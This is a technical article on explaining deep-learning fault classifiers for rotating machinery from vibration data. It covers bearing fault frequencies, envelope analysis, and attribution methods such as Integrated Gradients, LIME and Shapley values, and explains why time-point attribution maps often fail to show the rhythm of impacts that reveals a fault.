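# Explaining deep learning models for machine fault diagnosis from vibration data: what time-point attributions can and cannot show to engineers

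## What a faulty machine does to a vibration signal

Vibration-based fault diagnosis finds damage inside a rotating machine from the way its housing shakes. An accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration, sits on the casing of a motor, pump or gearbox and records the shaking as a long series of numbers. An analyst or a computer program uses those numbers to work out whether a part has failed, and which one. Much of the work concerns rolling bearings, in which balls or rollers run between an inner ring on the shaft and an outer ring in the housing. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that bearings account for 40% to 90% of failures in rotating machinery, depending on machine size.

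Over the past decade, researchers have trained many neural networks to diagnose faults directly from the raw signal. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) cites a survey of 80 deep learning approaches for bearings alone. These networks give a diagnosis without a reason, and an engineer deciding whether to stop a machine usually wants to know the reason. Attribution methods try to provide it by scoring each part of the input for how much it affected the network's output. How useful those scores are to an engineer depends on what a fault looks like in the signal, which is determined by the machine's mechanics.

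### One defect on the outer ring

In a ball bearing whose outer ring is fixed in the housing, the shaft turns the inner ring and the balls roll between the two rings, kept evenly spaced by a cage. If the outer ring's track has a small pit, each ball that rolls over it gives the bearing a very short knock. The knock sets the surrounding metal ringing like a struck bell, typically at several thousand hertz. The ringing dies away within a few thousandths of a second and starts again when the next ball reaches the pit.

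In such a signal, the structure rings after each impact at a high frequency, called the carrier frequency. The ringing repeats at a lower frequency, called the modulation frequency. For a local fault like this pit, the modulation frequency equals the characteristic fault frequency, which an engineer can compute from the shaft speed and the geometry of the bearing.

The modulation frequency is the better guide to which part has failed. In recordings from one test rig, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, found ringing near 2.87 and 3.4 kHz for an outer-ring fault and near 2.74 and 3.54 kHz for an inner-ring fault, which is not much of a difference. The repetition rates were 107.55 Hz and 162.45 Hz. (Chen and colleagues swap the labels "carrier" and "modulation" in a few places, so a reader of their paper should go by the units: the carrier is the one in kilohertz.)

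The repetition rates follow from simple rolling. A ball between a fixed outer ring and a turning inner ring travels round at a little under half the shaft speed. Multiply that by the number of balls, and the result is the rate at which balls pass a fixed point on the outer ring: the ball pass frequency, outer ring, or BPFO. A point on the inner ring moves with the shaft and overtakes the balls at a little over half the shaft speed, which gives the higher ball pass frequency, inner ring, or BPFI. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, give the standard formulas:

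BPFO = (n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos α)

BPFI = (n/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) · cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, f the shaft speed in revolutions per second, d the ball diameter, and D the pitch diameter, which is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The contact angle α describes how far the balls press sideways against the rings. For an ordinary ball bearing under a purely radial load, α is close to zero and its cosine is close to one. Adding the two formulas cancels the terms in d/D and leaves n · f, which is a handy check on published figures.

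The same paper uses a simple model of the whole signal. Write h(t) for the ringing after one impact:

h(t) = exp(−t/τ) · cos(2π · c · t)

where c is the carrier frequency and τ sets how fast the ringing decays. The vibration is then a train of equally spaced impacts, with a copy of h(t) starting at each of them, plus random noise for everything else the machine does. Mathematicians call this laying down of copies a convolution.

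Li and colleagues simulated a faulty bearing with impacts at 110 Hz, ringing at 3,900 Hz and a sampling rate of 12,000 samples a second. With their decay constant, the ringing falls to 5% of its initial height in about 40 samples, and the next impact comes after 109. The fault therefore adds almost nothing to the signal more than half of the time. Plots of raw vibration seldom look as clean as textbook drawings, and the simulation also included noise with ten times the power of the fault signal.

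A pit in the inner ring turns with the shaft and passes once per turn through the load zone, the part of the bearing that carries the weight. Impacts are stronger there, so they recur at BPFI but strengthen and weaken once per turn, as Tom (2015) describes in *A Primer on Vibrational Ball Bearing Feature Generation*. A pit in a fixed outer ring stays in the same place relative to the load, so its impacts are about equally strong. Tom considers this pattern the easiest to detect.

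### A worked example

The best-known public recordings come from Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* and are called the CWRU data. The experimenters used electro-discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks, to make a single pit in a bearing's inner ring, outer ring or one of its balls. They then reinstalled the bearing in a 2-horsepower motor and recorded it under loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, at speeds from 1,797 down to 1,720 revolutions per minute. According to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*, the pits are 0.007 to 0.040 inches (0.18 to 1.02 mm) across. Accelerometers on the motor housing sampled at 12 kHz, and for drive-end faults also at 48 kHz. The bearings with the three smaller pit sizes came from SKF and those with the two larger sizes from NTN, so pit size and bearing make change together.

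Chen and colleagues take the shaft speed as 30 Hz and list a BPFO of 107.55 Hz and a BPFI of 162.45 Hz for the drive-end bearing. These two frequencies add up to the number of balls times the shaft speed. Their sum is 270 Hz, or 9 × 30, so the bearing has nine balls. The table note "n=12: the number of rolling elements" is ambiguous, because elsewhere in the paper n is the multiple of shaft speed at which the healthy machine hums (360 Hz, or 12 × 30).

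The drive-end bearing is a type 6205. NSK's *6205 Series* lists nine balls of 7.938 mm, and Schaeffler's *6205* lists a bore of 25 mm and an outside diameter of 52 mm. If the balls run midway between the bore and the outside diameter, the pitch diameter is about 38.5 mm and the formula gives a BPFO of 107.2 Hz, close to the published value. The vibration-concepts paper calls D simply the bearing diameter, so it is easy to use the outside diameter by mistake, which gives 114.4 Hz. Where the geometry is unknown, Tom offers a rule of thumb of 0.4 · n · f for the outer ring and 0.6 · n · f for the inner. For this bearing it gives 108 and 162 Hz, which is accurate enough for practical use.

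A classifier processes the signal in short stretches, called windows, of a few thousand samples. Chen and colleagues use windows of 2,000 samples at 12 kHz. Each window lasts a sixth of a second, in which the shaft turns five times. The table lists what a window of that length contains.

| | Outer-ring fault | Inner-ring fault |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic frequency as a multiple of shaft speed | 3.585 | 5.415 |
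| Characteristic frequency at 30 Hz | 107.55 Hz | 162.45 Hz |
| Samples between impacts | about 112 | about 74 |
| Impacts in a window of 2,000 samples | about 18 | 27 |
| Nearest frequency that the window resolves | 108 Hz | 162 Hz |

No later processing can remove the limit in the last row. A spectrum, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, has a resolution equal to the sampling rate divided by the number of samples, here 12,000 / 2,000 = 6 Hz. It therefore has points at 102, 108 and 114 Hz but none between them. The outer-ring and inner-ring rates are nine steps apart, so they are easy to distinguish. But three times BPFO is 322.65 Hz and twice BPFI is 324.9 Hz, and the nearest point to both is 324 Hz. An engineer cannot tell the two faults apart from a peak there alone.

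A window's duration depends on both its number of samples and the sampling rate. The vibration-concepts study used 3,000-sample windows from 48 kHz recordings. Each window lasts only a sixteenth of a second, holds six or seven outer-ring impacts and resolves 16 Hz. The study also tried 9,000-sample windows, which resolve a little over 5 Hz.

Gear faults also produce repeating patterns, but at lower frequencies. In an industrial gearbox that Chen and colleagues recorded, the teeth meshed 630 times a second, and faults modulated the vibration at the rotation speed of one gear or the other, 30 Hz or 7.683 Hz. At the lower speed, a window of 2,000 samples covers only about one and a quarter turns, so it captures little of the repetition that would identify the faulty gear.

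### How an analyst finds the repetition

An obvious thing to try is an ordinary spectrum of the raw signal and a search for a peak at 107.55 Hz. It mostly fails. Suppose the ringing at carrier frequency c grows and shrinks at modulation frequency m:

(1 + a · cos 2πmt) · cos 2πct = cos 2πct + (a/2) · cos 2π(c − m)t + (a/2) · cos 2π(c + m)t

The right-hand side has components at c, c − m and c + m, but none at m. For a carrier at 2,870 Hz, the fault produces smaller peaks, called sidebands, at about 2,762 and 2,978 Hz. Impacts also put some energy at BPFO and its low multiples, but other machine noise usually masks it, as both Tom and Li and colleagues note.

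An analyst could measure the spacing of the sidebands if the balls only rolled, but they also slip a little, so the impacts come slightly early or late. Li and colleagues imitated this by shifting each simulated impact at random by up to 8 samples. One cycle of their 3,900 Hz ringing lasts about 3 samples, so a shift of 8 scrambles its phase and smears the sidebands into one another. The same shift is only about 7% of the 109 samples between impacts, so the rhythm of the impacts can still be measured, and analysts discard the ringing.

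Envelope analysis does this in a few steps.

1. Compute BPFO, BPFI and the other characteristic frequencies from the shaft speed at the time of the recording and from the geometry of the bearing.
2. Filter the signal so that only a band around the resonance remains. Brüel & Kjær's *Envelope analysis*, an application note from a maker of measuring instruments, treats this step as standard. Decker and colleagues skip it in their comparison of models with engineers, on the grounds that the raw signal often works well enough as a baseline.
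3. Take the envelope, the outline that a pencil would draw over the tops of the oscillations. The usual tool is the Hilbert transform, which produces a copy of the signal with every frequency component a quarter of a cycle late. At each moment the envelope is the square root of the signal squared plus the copy squared.
4. Compute the spectrum of the envelope. In this envelope spectrum a repeating impact produces a peak at the modulation frequency and at its multiples.
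5. Compare the peaks with the computed frequencies. Peaks at 107.55, 215.1 and 322.65 Hz point to the outer ring. A peak at 162.45 Hz flanked by smaller ones 30 Hz to either side points to the inner ring, since the shaft carries that fault in and out of the load zone.

The comparison needs a tolerance because the formulas assume that balls roll without sliding in a bearing with its original dimensions. Real balls slip, the load angle varies, and wear changes the clearances. Decker and colleagues count every frequency within 2% of BPFO or one of its multiples as one an engineer would check. Tom allows for deviations of 5% to 10%. In the CWRU example, a 2% tolerance covers 105.4 to 109.7 Hz, and the spectrum of a 2,000-sample window has only one point in that range.

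Assuming the wrong shaft speed adds another error. Between no load and full load, the CWRU motor slows from 1,797 to 1,720 revolutions per minute, which moves BPFO from 107.4 to 102.8 Hz. That is a drop of over 4%, so an analyst who assumed the wrong speed would look outside the 2% range. The shift hardly matters in a short window, where it is smaller than one step of the spectrum, but it does matter in the longer recordings an analyst normally has. Li and colleagues, for example, took 32,768 samples at a time, which gives a frequency resolution of about 0.37 Hz.

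### Real faults without a peak

Some damaged bearings show no peak at all. The clearest examples come from the Paderborn data, which Paderborn University in Germany recorded on a test motor at 64 kHz and at different shaft speeds. The experimenters cut or machined faults into the rings of some bearings and ran others in accelerated lifetime tests, which wear a bearing out quickly, until damage developed. For their study of outer-ring faults, Decker and colleagues used six healthy bearings, six with artificial damage and five with genuine damage. They show two recordings of a genuine fault side by side. One has strong peaks at BPFO and its multiples in the envelope spectrum, and the other has none that an expert could use.

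They also roughly measured how common the problem is, using a simple rule in place of an engineer. The rule computes the envelope spectrum of each window and raises an alarm if BPFO and its multiples hold more than a set share of the energy. On the artificial faults, it caught 82% of the damaged windows, and 95% of its alarms were correct. On the genuine faults, it caught 75%, and only 70% of its alarms were correct, even though they had tuned the threshold separately for each data set. A skilled analyst who filtered around the resonance first would presumably do better.

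Whether a fault produces peaks at the characteristic frequencies depends partly on the age of the damage. Tom divides the last fifth of a bearing's life into four stages. In the first, the cracks lie below the surface and produce signs at ultrasonic frequencies of roughly 20 to 60 kHz, which a 12 kHz recording cannot capture because its limit is 6 kHz. The peaks emerge in the middle stages. In the final stage, with perhaps 1% of the bearing's life left, the edges of the pit have worn smooth and damage has spread around the rings, so the impacts are no longer regularly spaced and the peaks sink back into the rising noise. A shrinking peak can therefore mean that the bearing is close to failure.

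A signal can also contain information about a fault even when its envelope spectrum lacks the expected peak. Li and colleagues analysed a test in which a bearing ran until its outer ring failed. In a recording from about three and a half days into the run, more than three days before the end, the envelope spectrum showed no evident characteristic frequency, although they had first filtered the signal to the band with the sharpest impulses. Their own method, which counts how many peaks in the raw spectrum are multiples of the same base frequency, singled out 230.4 Hz, which they identify with the outer ring. This is only one recording, but a neural network might likewise detect real faults from evidence that the standard procedure misses.

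### What an end-to-end classifier receives and returns

A classifier is end-to-end if it goes from raw samples to a diagnosis without any step that an engineer designed, such as filtering or taking the envelope. The network in Chen and colleagues' study is typical. It takes one window of 2,000 numbers and outputs one number per class. For the CWRU data, the classes are healthy, inner-ring fault, ball fault and outer-ring fault. The class with the highest number is the diagnosis. Training adjusts the network's weights on windows labelled with the correct class until its outputs match the labels.

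In between, the network slides short filters along the signal, keeps the strongest responses, and repeats this on the results, layer after layer. The first filters span 7 samples, about two cycles of ringing. Each value in the last of these layers depends on a stretch of about 640 samples, long enough to contain five or six outer-ring impacts. A network of this design could therefore pick up the spacing of the impacts. It could also reach the right answer from the pitch of the ringing alone, and its output would look the same either way.

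Such a network does not receive the shaft speed, ball count or characteristic frequencies that an engineer relies on. The researchers also rescale the data beforehand, in the Paderborn work to values between −1 and 1. If they rescale each window separately, this also removes the overall strength of the vibration. The missing shaft speed matters most when the machine's speed changes. Decker and colleagues trained on recordings at 1,500 revolutions per minute and tested at 900. At the lower speed, BPFO drops by 40% and the gap between impacts grows by two thirds, but the structure still rings at the same carrier frequencies.

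## How to compute an importance score for each time point

Suppose a window x holds 2,000 samples from the CWRU motor, and f(x) is the "outer-ring fault" output of the end-to-end classifier described above. A time-point map is a list of 2,000 scores, one per sample, which software usually draws as colour along the signal.

Some attribution methods use the network's gradients, the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs, so they need access to the network's internals. Others only need to run the network on altered windows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys both kinds in one notation, which most of the formulas below follow with small changes.

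### Scores from gradients

Plain gradient saliency gives sample i the score

s_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

A score of 0.2 means that a small increase h in that sample, with all others fixed, raises the output by about 0.2 · h. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 2,000 scores.

A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes in the input, and these often barely affect a confident classifier's output. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Saliency would give the input a score near zero, although it is the function's only input. Much the same happens when a network gives a fault a probability of 0.999. A variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the sample's value, which at x = 1 still gives 0.034.

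Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting slopes along a straight route from a background signal b to the window:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, a program mixes b and x in 20 to 300 steps, from pure background to pure window. It computes the slope for each sample at every step, averages that sample's slopes, and multiplies the average by the sample's value minus its background value. In the one-input example, with a background of 0, the average slope and the score are both 0.993. A score of 0.05 means that the sample's move away from the background adds 0.05 to the output along this route. If b is a flat line at zero, the mixtures are quieter copies of the same recording, and the scores divide up the change in output between silence and the full recording.

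Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, scores positions in the network's last convolutional layer instead of samples. That layer has many channels, each a short series A_k(t) of filter responses at T positions:

w_k = (1/T) · Σ_t ∂f/∂A_k(t)

L(t) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(t))

The weight w_k is the average slope of channel k. The score L(t) is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in general aviation, then interpolates the scores to the length of the input. In Chen and colleagues' network, the last convolution leaves 11 positions for 2,000 samples, so each score covers about 180 samples, more than the 112 between outer-ring impacts. Interpolation draws a smooth curve between the scores but adds no detail.

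### Scores from altered windows

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one window.

1. Make many altered copies z of the window. In the version that Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz (2025), in *DiffLIME*, describe, random noise goes onto every sample. Other versions swap randomly chosen samples or patches for background values.
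2. Run the network on each copy and record f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the window, π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)/σ).
4. Find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the scores. If the copies are made by adding noise, a coefficient is a kind of smoothed slope. If they are made by swapping patches, it estimates how much the output changes when a patch is kept rather than replaced. The scores depend on σ, how much the copies differ from the original, and the random draw. A linear model with 2,000 coefficients needs more than 2,000 copies, or a penalty on large coefficients, to have a single best fit.

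DiffLIME makes the copies with a diffusion model, a network that generates signals by removing noise step by step. Solis-Martin and colleagues trained this model to produce more plausible copies, because adding independent noise to each sample ruins the smooth ringing of a vibration signal. They also gave the linear model extra inputs, such as the window's five strongest frequencies and the shape of its envelope. In one correctly classified inner-ring fault, these inputs made up 19% of the total importance.

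On CWRU and a second bearing data set, JNUB, with two networks for each, DiffLIME's explanations of similar windows differed about half as much as LIME's in all four cases. Removing the parts DiffLIME highlighted lowered the network's confidence only slightly more than removing those LIME highlighted (0.380 against 0.365 for one CWRU network, with standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.010). Another test had known answers because the network was trained on ten artificial classes, each tied to one envelope shape. DiffLIME ranked the right shape first in 40% of cases and in the top three in nearly 60%, where guessing would give 10% and 30%.

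The windows had only 128 samples, which at 12 kHz is slightly longer than the time between two outer-ring impacts, and the four fault classifiers labeled 55% to 77% of them correctly. Good explanations of these networks are little evidence that the method would work as well on networks whose windows contain many impacts. After a one-off preparation of about 1,000 seconds, each explanation took about one second, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 seconds for LIME.

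Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit fairly among players. Here the players are samples. Let v(S) be the network's average output when the samples in a set S keep their true values and all the others take theirs from a background signal. The score of sample i is

φ_i = Σ_S [s! · (d − s − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, s is the size of S, and d is the number of samples. There is an easier way to picture it. Start from a background signal, switch the samples to their true values one at a time in random order, and note how far the output moves at sample i's turn. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders.

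SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, and several borrow from the techniques above. KernelSHAP is LIME with swaps and particular weights, which make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit covers every possible set. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many backgrounds.

### What stands in for a missing sample

The choice of background can change a map. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that computes x₁ · x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Against a background of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. Against (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Both maps are correct. The output rises by 1 in each case, but only x₂ differs from the second background.

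The same thing happens in larger models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to forecasts of a small chaotic system whose states form two lobes. When the background is the average state, the scores are roughly alike in both lobes. When it is a state at the edge of the left lobe, the scores are close to zero near that state and grow towards the right lobe.

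Engineers working with vibration have three usual candidates.

The default baseline in much software is a flat line at zero. This corresponds to a silent machine, and a network trained only on running machines has never seen such an input, so its output can be unpredictable. It helps to run the network on the flat line before computing a map. If the network already assigns it a high outer-ring probability, there is little increase in probability to divide among the time points. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites studies in other fields where a zero baseline gave unreliable maps, and one comparison of several baselines that found no single best one.

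In some data, the average of the training windows is a more realistic background than zeros. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on five data sets: two of hand gestures, one of eye movements, one of exercise recordings and one of starlight. They mostly scored about the same, and where they clearly differed, the average usually scored better. In most of those data sets, though, the average still resembles a real example, such as a gesture. Vibration windows start at arbitrary moments, so impacts and ringing fall in different places and largely cancel when averaged. The average of many such windows is therefore close to a flat line and differs little from zeros.

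A background of real recordings still contains vibration, and an engineer can choose which recordings to compare the window with. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows how this choice changes the scores on simulated faults, although it scores frequencies instead of time points. Fault 1 rang at 2.5 kHz and fault 2 at 3.5 kHz. For a fault-2 window, backgrounds from the same class gave scores near zero, because the replacement data resembled the original. Fault-1 backgrounds gave credit to the absence of the 2.5 kHz ringing as well as the presence of the 3.5 kHz ringing, whereas healthy backgrounds gave no credit to the absence. A healthy background therefore suits an engineer who wants to know why the network raised an alarm, and a background of inner-ring faults suits one who wants to know why it diagnosed an outer-ring fault instead. A mixed background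 combines these comparisons in proportion to the number of recordings from each class. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) gives the classes equal weight by averaging one prototype from each.

A background can also isolate one property of the signal. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients with 200 steps on data from several pressure sensors. One of its backgrounds replaces each sensor's signal with its mean, so the scores can come only from variation over time. Another keeps the variation and removes the mean, so the scores can come only from the steady pressure level.

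### Patches, outputs and signs

Scoring patches, or short segments of neighbouring samples, instead of single points takes less computation but gives a coarser map. Papadeas and colleagues tried eight ways of segmenting a series and found that the number of segments mattered more than the method. Equal-length segments did as well as or better than most of the elaborate algorithms. The researchers also recommend dividing a segment's score by its length before plotting it point by point. A 100-sample patch with a score of 0.2 then contributes 0.002 per sample. If every sample received the full 0.2, the patch's scores would add up to 20.

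Scoring larger parts of a signal seems to make maps less sensitive to the choice of background signals. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports a test on four data sets that kept one series fixed and changed only the set of background signals, ten times. KernelSHAP's maps varied the most, and methods that score segments or groups of segments were mostly steadier. For vibration, the patch length determines which events a score can separate. A patch of 10 samples covers two or three cycles of ringing at 3 kHz, while a patch of 100 nearly covers the gap between outer-ring impacts and gives a single score to an impact and the quiet after it.

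Importance scores also depend on the choice of classifier output. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sarpong and Commey define f as the raw score. With probabilities, a sample's Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores add up to zero across the classes, because a gain for one class has to come from the others. With raw scores, a sample can raise both "outer ring" and "inner ring". To see why the network preferred one to the other, an engineer can subtract one raw-score map from the other, which gives exactly the map of the difference between the two raw scores.

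The sign of a score is often lost, because many saliency plots show absolute values and Grad-CAM discards negative totals. In a Shapley or Integrated Gradients map, a positive score means that the sample's actual value, compared with the background, raised the output. The sample need not contain part of the fault. For example, a quiet stretch can score positively for "healthy" because the background has an impact there. Adding up signed scores over a patch preserves the total, but scores such as +0.03 and −0.03 can cancel. Adding up absolute values avoids this, but the total no longer matches the change in output.

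### What the computation costs

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every possible subset of the samples, and d samples have 2^d subsets. A window of 2,000 samples has 2^2000 subsets, or about 10^602, which is too many for any computer to enumerate. Grouping the samples into 20 patches and scoring each patch as a unit reduces the number to about a million.

Permutation sampling uses a few random orders instead of all of them. Each order takes d steps, and each step runs the network once for every background signal. With 5 orders and 15 backgrounds, that is

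2,000 × 5 × 15 = 150,000 runs

for one map of one window. Chen and colleagues, in the SHEP paper, also give a count with an extra factor of two, which applies if the program goes through each order forwards and then backwards. The total is then 300,000.

SHEP cuts the number of orders to the equivalent of one by keeping only the two extreme cases. "Remove one" takes the complete window, replaces patch i with background values and records the fall in output. "Add one" takes a background signal, inserts patch i from the window and records the rise. The SHEP score is the average of the two:

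SHEP_i = ½ · [f(x) − f(x without i)] + ½ · [f(b with i) − f(b)]

with f averaged over the background signals. The removal step alone is the older method of occlusion, which picks up what is present in the window. The adding step also picks up what is present in the background and missing from the window.

| Method, for one window of 2,000 samples | Needs from the network | Runs | Scores add up to the change in output |
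|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | gradients | 1 | no |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and a convolutional layer | 1 | no |
| Integrated Gradients, 200 steps, 1 background | gradients | 200 | yes, nearly |
| Integrated Gradients, 200 steps, 15 backgrounds | gradients | 3,000 | yes, nearly |
| LIME | outputs only | 1 per altered copy | not in general |
| SHEP, 15 backgrounds | outputs only | 60,000 | not in general |
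| Shapley, 5 orders both ways, 15 backgrounds | outputs only | 300,000 | yes |
| Shapley, exact, 15 backgrounds | outputs only | about 10^603 | yes |

Chen and colleagues timed SHEP on simulated windows of 2,000 samples, after converting the windows into frequencies and related quantities with a reversible transform. They use "SHAP" to mean the permutation estimate with 5 orders.

| Quantity scored | Patches | SHEP | SHAP |
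|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 335 | 11.55 s | 61.26 s |
| Frequency | 22 | 0.38 s | 18.17 s |
| Envelope spectrum | 124 | 2.40 s | 23.40 s |
| Envelope spectrum | 12 | 0.23 s | 18.53 s |
| Carrier and modulation frequency together | 912 | 130.17 s | 656.88 s |
| Carrier and modulation frequency together | 65 | 3.41 s | 50.62 s |

With the finest patches, SHEP is five to ten times as fast as SHAP. The gap widens with coarser patches, partly because the SHAP times for frequencies and envelopes never drop much below 18 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that SHEP makes real-time explanation feasible. A simulated window lasts 0.2 seconds, so even the fastest setting falls slightly behind a continuous stream, but a program that explains only the alarms would have plenty of time. The coarsest patches also lose detail. With 22 frequency patches, the credit for fault 2's ringing merged with the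 credit for the absence of fault 1's.

To check the scores, they computed the cosine similarity between SHEP and SHAP maps, which is 1 if two maps have the same shape. On CWRU and on their gearbox data, most values exceeded 0.8, well above those for two simpler methods that only erase or rescale parts of the input. Similarity rose with larger patches and was lower for two-dimensional maps. This is decent evidence that SHEP finds roughly the same regions as SHAP, although the SHAP maps are rough estimates from 5 orders.

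Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, which SHEP can get wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 if three particular patches are all present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them lowers the output by 1, and adding any one to an empty background leaves it at 0, so SHEP gives each patch ½. The scores add up to 1.5, although the output changes by only 1 when all three patches are added. The Shapley values are ⅓ each. A network that relies on the spacing of impacts also needs several of them at once, so SHEP scores are safer to use as a ranking than as amounts.

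### What the total guarantees

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values share one exact property:

Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f(b)

with f(b) averaged if there are several backgrounds. Suppose a four-class network is always right and completely certain, and the background holds five windows of each class. The outer-ring probability averages 0.25 over the background and is 1 for the window, so the 2,000 scores add up to 0.75, an average of 0.000375 each. With healthy windows alone as the background, they add up to 1.

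For Integrated Gradients, the sum of the scores is an easy check on the arithmetic, because a gap between it and the total change in the model's output usually means too few steps. The sum can't check permutation sampling, because the changes in output along any single order add up exactly to the total. Even one random order gives the right sum, however noisy the individual scores. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so cutting it tenfold takes 500 orders instead of 5.

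The sum also holds for a network with random weights, and it does not determine how the total is divided among the time points. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement comes from different backgrounds and routes, and some may come from the altered windows, which can be signals that no machine would produce. For instance, switching single samples at random between two recordings creates jagged noise unlike anything in the training data, but the averages still include the network's outputs for it.

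A map whose scores add up correctly is not necessarily physically meaningful either. An engineer can compare a peak in an envelope spectrum with the computed BPFO, but a map has no such reference value, as *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out. An expert therefore has to judge by eye whether the highlighted stretches of signal make sense.

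## What a time-point map shows, and why the fault is usually missing from it

Time-point maps for bearings and gears are hard to judge by eye because the evidence of a fault lies in the spacing between impacts, while the maps score individual samples. Two models that respond to different properties of a signal can therefore have nearly the same map, even when both maps are computed exactly.

### Two models with nearly the same map

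Take a window that is zero everywhere except for four impacts. Each impact is a single sample of height 1, and neighbouring impacts lie T samples apart. Model A measures periodicity. It multiplies each sample by the one T samples later and adds up the products:

A(x) = Σ_t x(t) · x(t + T)

Model B measures energy:

B(x) = Σ_t x(t)²

Model A outputs 3, because the four impacts form three pairs spaced T apart. Model B outputs 4. If T is the time between outer-ring impacts, model A is a crude detector of outer-ring faults, while model B responds to any strong vibration regardless of its rhythm.

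Integrated Gradients with a flat zero background gives both maps. Sample t appears in two of model A's products, one with the sample T later and one with the sample T earlier, so the slope of A with respect to it is x(t + T) + x(t − T). Along the route from silence to the full window, every sample has the value α · x, and the slope shrinks by the same factor α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half. Multiplying the average slope by the sample's own value gives

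φ_A(t) = ½ · x(t) · [x(t + T) + x(t − T)]

The two middle impacts each have a neighbour on both sides and score 1, while the two outer ones have a single neighbour and score 0.5. For model B the slope is 2x(t), and the same steps give φ_B(t) = x(t)², which is 1 for every impact. Shapley values match these scores for both models, because they split the credit for a product equally between its two factors.

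| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, even spacing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Model B, even spacing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model A, third impact moved by T/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B, third impact moved by T/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With even spacing, both maps mark the same four samples and are zero everywhere else. The only trace of the rhythm is the lower score at the two ends, which matters less as the number of impacts grows. An outer-ring window from the CWRU motor contains about 18 impacts. Sixteen would score 1 in both maps, and the cosine similarity between the maps would be 0.99. An engineer who noticed the weaker ends would probably assume the software caused them.

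Moving the third impact later by half a period distinguishes the two models. Only the first two impacts are still T apart, so model A's output falls from 3 to 1, while model B's stays at 4. In model A's map, the fourth impact's attribution also drops from 0.5 to 0, even though that impact did not move, because the third impact is no longer T before it.

Maps of real networks are harder to read than these. Decker and colleagues show the scores from two attribution methods for a convolutional network that correctly recognised a genuine outer-ring fault in the Paderborn data. The window has 16,000 samples, a quarter of a second at 64 kHz, and they call the raw attributions "incomprehensible". Yet scores computed on the envelope spectrum of the same signal were highest at BPFO, so the network was right for a reason an engineer would accept, and the time-point maps did not show it. This is one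 signal, and the researchers chose it to introduce their own alternative.

### Evidence that lies between the samples

A network that uses the rhythm of a fault compares samples with one another, and a time-point map has to divide the result of each comparison among the samples involved. Model A's map divides the results fairly and its scores add up to the correct total, but they don't show the distance T, which the model is built to use. Scoring pairs of samples instead is possible, but a window of 2,000 samples has almost two million pairs.

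Time-point maps are worst at showing the gaps between impacts. With a zero background, a sample whose value is zero always scores zero, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the sample's difference from the background, which is zero, and a Shapley method replaces a zero with another zero. An engineer can use the quiet stretch to see that the impacts are 112 samples apart and not 74, but it scores zero however the network uses it. Only a background that vibrates during the gap can give the gap a nonzero score.

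The same difficulty arises with signals other than impacts. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) introduce it with a model that recognises the frequency of a single sine wave, for which no particular peak or trough matters. They then tested a real network on a similar task, identifying which of four frequencies were present in a sum of sine waves 2,560 samples long. The network was right 99.9% of the time. They explained its outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and splits it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed. On a signal with all four frequencies, the scores were spread almost evenly across the whole window.

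The speech experiments gave a similar result. For a network that classified speakers as male or female from the raw sound, the scores were spread fairly evenly over the loud part of the recording. Model B would give much the same map, although the network relied on the pitch of the voice.

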